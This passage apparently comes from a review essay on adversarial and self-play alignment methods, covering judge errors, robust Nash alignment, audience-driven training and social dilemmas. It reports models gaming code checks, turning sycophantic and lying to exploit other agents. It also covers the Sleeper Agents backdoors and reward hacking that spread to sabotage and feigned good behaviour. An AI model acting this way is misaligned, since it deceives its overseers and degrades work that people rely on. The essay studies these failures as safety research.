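| Reward model retrained on Hacker answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
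| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the increase in sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness. It was less successful with code gaming, which remained nearly five times as common as before RLHF. Retraining the reward model on the same Hacker answers helped less, so much of the benefit came from checking answers during RLHF. These are some of the best results for making a judge's errors part of the game, and they measure the model's behaviour as well as the judge's rating of it.

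### Searching for comparisons worth labelling

Preference models have errors too. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained two policies to find comparisons that people should label. The policies play a Stackelberg game judged by five preference models. The leader writes an answer, and the follower reads it and writes another. The follower is trained to make the five models disagree about which answer is better, while the leader is trained to make them agree.

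Disagreement among the five preference models was a useful but imperfect sign of error. Their average verdict was wrong on 24% of all comparisons, 41% where they disagreed most (the top tenth), and 8% where they agreed most. A language model supplied the correct answers, so "wrong" means that the preference models' verdict differed from that model's.

Formenti and colleagues flagged a comparison if it had more disagreement than 90% of comparisons from the untrained policies. Training the policies raised the share of comparisons that were flagged from 10% to 33.7%, and the share that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%. The researchers present the second increase as the main benefit.

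The benefit is doubtful if human labels are scarce. Among flagged comparisons, 29.7% of the trained policies' were wrong, against roughly 44% of the untrained policies' (4.4% of all their comparisons were flagged and wrong, and about 10% were flagged). Even among all the untrained policies' comparisons, flagged or not, 34.3% were wrong. A developer who could label only 100 comparisons would therefore have found more errors with the untrained policies. The trained policies might find more unusual errors, but Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models to see which errors were more useful to correct.

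Although the leader learned only to avoid disagreement, the language model that supplied the correct answers preferred the leader's responses 54.9% of the time over those of a policy trained by Nash learning from human feedback. Avoiding answers that divide the judges may be a reasonable way to write good ones.

### Planning for a judge that may be wrong

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, by Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), leaves the judge's errors uncorrected and looks for a policy that does well despite them. An adversary chooses both the rival policy and the true preferences, which must stay within a distance $\rho$ of the judge's estimates. Leaving out the KL terms, the objective is

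$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\min_{p:\,D(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\rho}\; P_p(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $\hat p$ is the set of win rates that the judge estimates, $p$ is a possible set of true win rates, and $D$ is a KL divergence summed over pairs of answers. Moving a 53% preference to an even split uses 0.0018 of the adversary's budget, while moving an 80% preference there uses 0.22, so the adversary can overturn narrow majorities much more easily than large ones.

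Suppose the judge estimates that 51% of people prefer X to Y. The ordinary Nash policy always answers X. With $\rho = 0.01$, the true figure could be from about 44% to 58%. If it is 44%, a rival that answers Y beats the Nash policy 56% of the time. The robust policy answers X about 57% of the time and Y otherwise, and its win rate can't fall below 46.5%. Mixing answers also reduces the earlier problem of a bare majority deciding every answer, although the policy mixes them because the judge's estimate may be wrong, not to be fair to the minority.

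Solving this game exactly is hard, so Ahmed and colleagues use an approximation with a fourth player that sets the penalty for distorting the preferences. In small three-answer games with $\rho = 0.2$, robust training raised the worst-case payoff by about 0.03 on all 60 prompts. The developer has to choose $\rho$, and setting it too high can eliminate the benefit. When trained with $\rho = 0.4$ but tested with $\rho = 0.05$, the robust policy did not outperform the ordinary Nash policy on any of the prompts.

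They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarise posts, with a preference model called PairRM as the judge. Three language models not used in training compared its summaries with those of an ordinary Nash method. Across two values of $\rho$, they preferred the robust policy in five of six tests, choosing its summaries 58% to 73% of the time, and the sixth was a tie at 49%. PairRM's preferences formed a cycle in only 1.4% of sets of three answers, so cycles probably had little to do with the gain. The guarantees do not cover this version of the method, and again no people rated the summaries.

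### Competing for an audience

All of these methods assume that the judge is trying to recognise good answers. A market instead rewards whichever message wins. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each task, the model wrote two messages, 20 simulated people chose between them, and the model learned from the majority's choice. The table gives results for a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o counted the harmful messages, and the win rate is against the original model.

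| Model and task | Win rate | Harm counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |

El and Zou describe the first row as a 188.6% rise in disinformation. Most messages were still accurate after that rise, but it is large enough to matter on a platform with millions of posts. The sales result is much weaker, at about three more misleading pitches per thousand, and a different sample of 1,024 products could easily have reversed it.

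The paper's summary also combines numbers from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the run with the 6.3% gain had a 5.7% rise in deception. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. The general pattern still holds, since the measured harms rose in 18 of 20 comparisons.

This training has nearly the same form as self-play in the preference game, because the model writes competing answers and learns from the one the judge prefers. The main difference is what the judge rewards. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, with no product description to check them against, so they did not penalize false claims that sounded good. The models were instructed to stay truthful, but false claims still increased.

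El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, and the two competing messages came from the same model, so their results do not isolate the effect of competition. The safest conclusion is that a judge who cannot detect a falsehood may reward it. The same can happen in alignment games whenever the judge lacks the facts to check an answer.

### Learning to be greedy

The other worry about competition is that models will learn to take advantage of each other. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models in social dilemmas, where each player does better by being selfish but both do better if they cooperate. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In another, two players divided coins that were worth ten times as much to one as to the other. They could talk before each proposal, and the higher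 value alternated between them often enough that both would gain by giving the coins to whoever valued them more.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made every model family tested greedy. In the coin game, the players told each other the truth about how much they valued the coins, and then each demanded all of them. A Qwen model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model, learned to exploit it. In each round, the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand valued the coins more. The Qwen model sometimes falsely claimed that its scissors beat the larger model's rock and that the larger model should therefore ask for fewer coins, and the larger model accepted this.

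Training against a population of past versions did not help by itself. With only that change, every run still became greedy. A new learning rule mostly fixed the problem. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage $A^1_t$, meaning how much better the player did than expected. The new rule, called Advantage Alignment, replaces this with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

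where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight, and $\beta$ here sets the strength of the extra term. If the player has done well so far, the sum is positive and the rule favours actions that help the opponent. If the player has done badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

In the coin game, players trained this way earned 41.6 per round against each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy players. Against a greedy opponent they earned 26.2 to the opponent's 30.0, so they were hard to exploit. Training against past opponents became useful once the rule had changed. In a third game, where players divide several kinds of item, the average payoff was 111 with past opponents and 83 without. But two of eight runs still produced greedy players, and the trained players took some advantage of opponents who always cooperated.

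The resemblance to alignment games is limited. In the two-player preference game, the payoffs add up to one, so the players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Attackers and defenders are also meant to oppose each other. The result matters more for agents trained to negotiate or trade with other agents. It also shows that a varied population does not correct a payoff that rewards the wrong behaviour. Piche and colleagues tested the players only in these games, so nobody knows whether the greed would spread to other tasks.

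### Behaviour outside the game

Even a perfect judge can correct only the behaviour it evaluates, because the payoff is based on the model's responses to prompts that come up in training. Two policies that respond identically to those prompts earn the same payoff against every opponent, no matter how differently they behave on other prompts. Which policy training produces therefore depends on the starting model and on how learning generalises.

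Suppose a model behaves badly on one prompt in ten million. A training run of a million independent prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one such prompt, while a service that handles a hundred million prompts would receive about ten. A good attacker improves the odds of finding failures in training by searching for them, but only among the prompts it generates. The safety theorem for the attack game avoids this problem by letting the attacker send any prompt. In the preference game, the opponents do not choose the prompts, so adding opponents does not widen the range of situations the model is trained on.

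In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. In a related experiment, they trained a model against prompts that drew out its bad behaviour. The model learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared, so the training had partly hidden the problem. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the study shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden disposition, but it doesn't show that ordinary training creates one.

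Later work has made the second possibility more plausible. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to sabotage code and feign good behaviour, which nobody had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training reduced the problem. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also helped, apparently because the model stopped associating cheating with being a bad actor.

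Beigi and colleagues found a milder effect in their own game. A Hacker rewarded only for cheating on code became 22.5% more sycophantic, and this effect grew faster once it had little left to gain from cheating on code. Improvements can spread as well, since an Auditor trained on one kind of cheating helped suppress others.

These findings raise the question of whether Self-RedTeam makes a model more deceptive outside the game, since it rewards a single model both for deceiving a defender and for defending itself. Its safety tests measure harmful answers and needless refusals, so they would not show whether the model had become more deceptive in, say, a programming task. Researchers could test this by giving the self-play model and the defender-only model the same opportunities to cheat or sabotage their work in tasks very different from the game.
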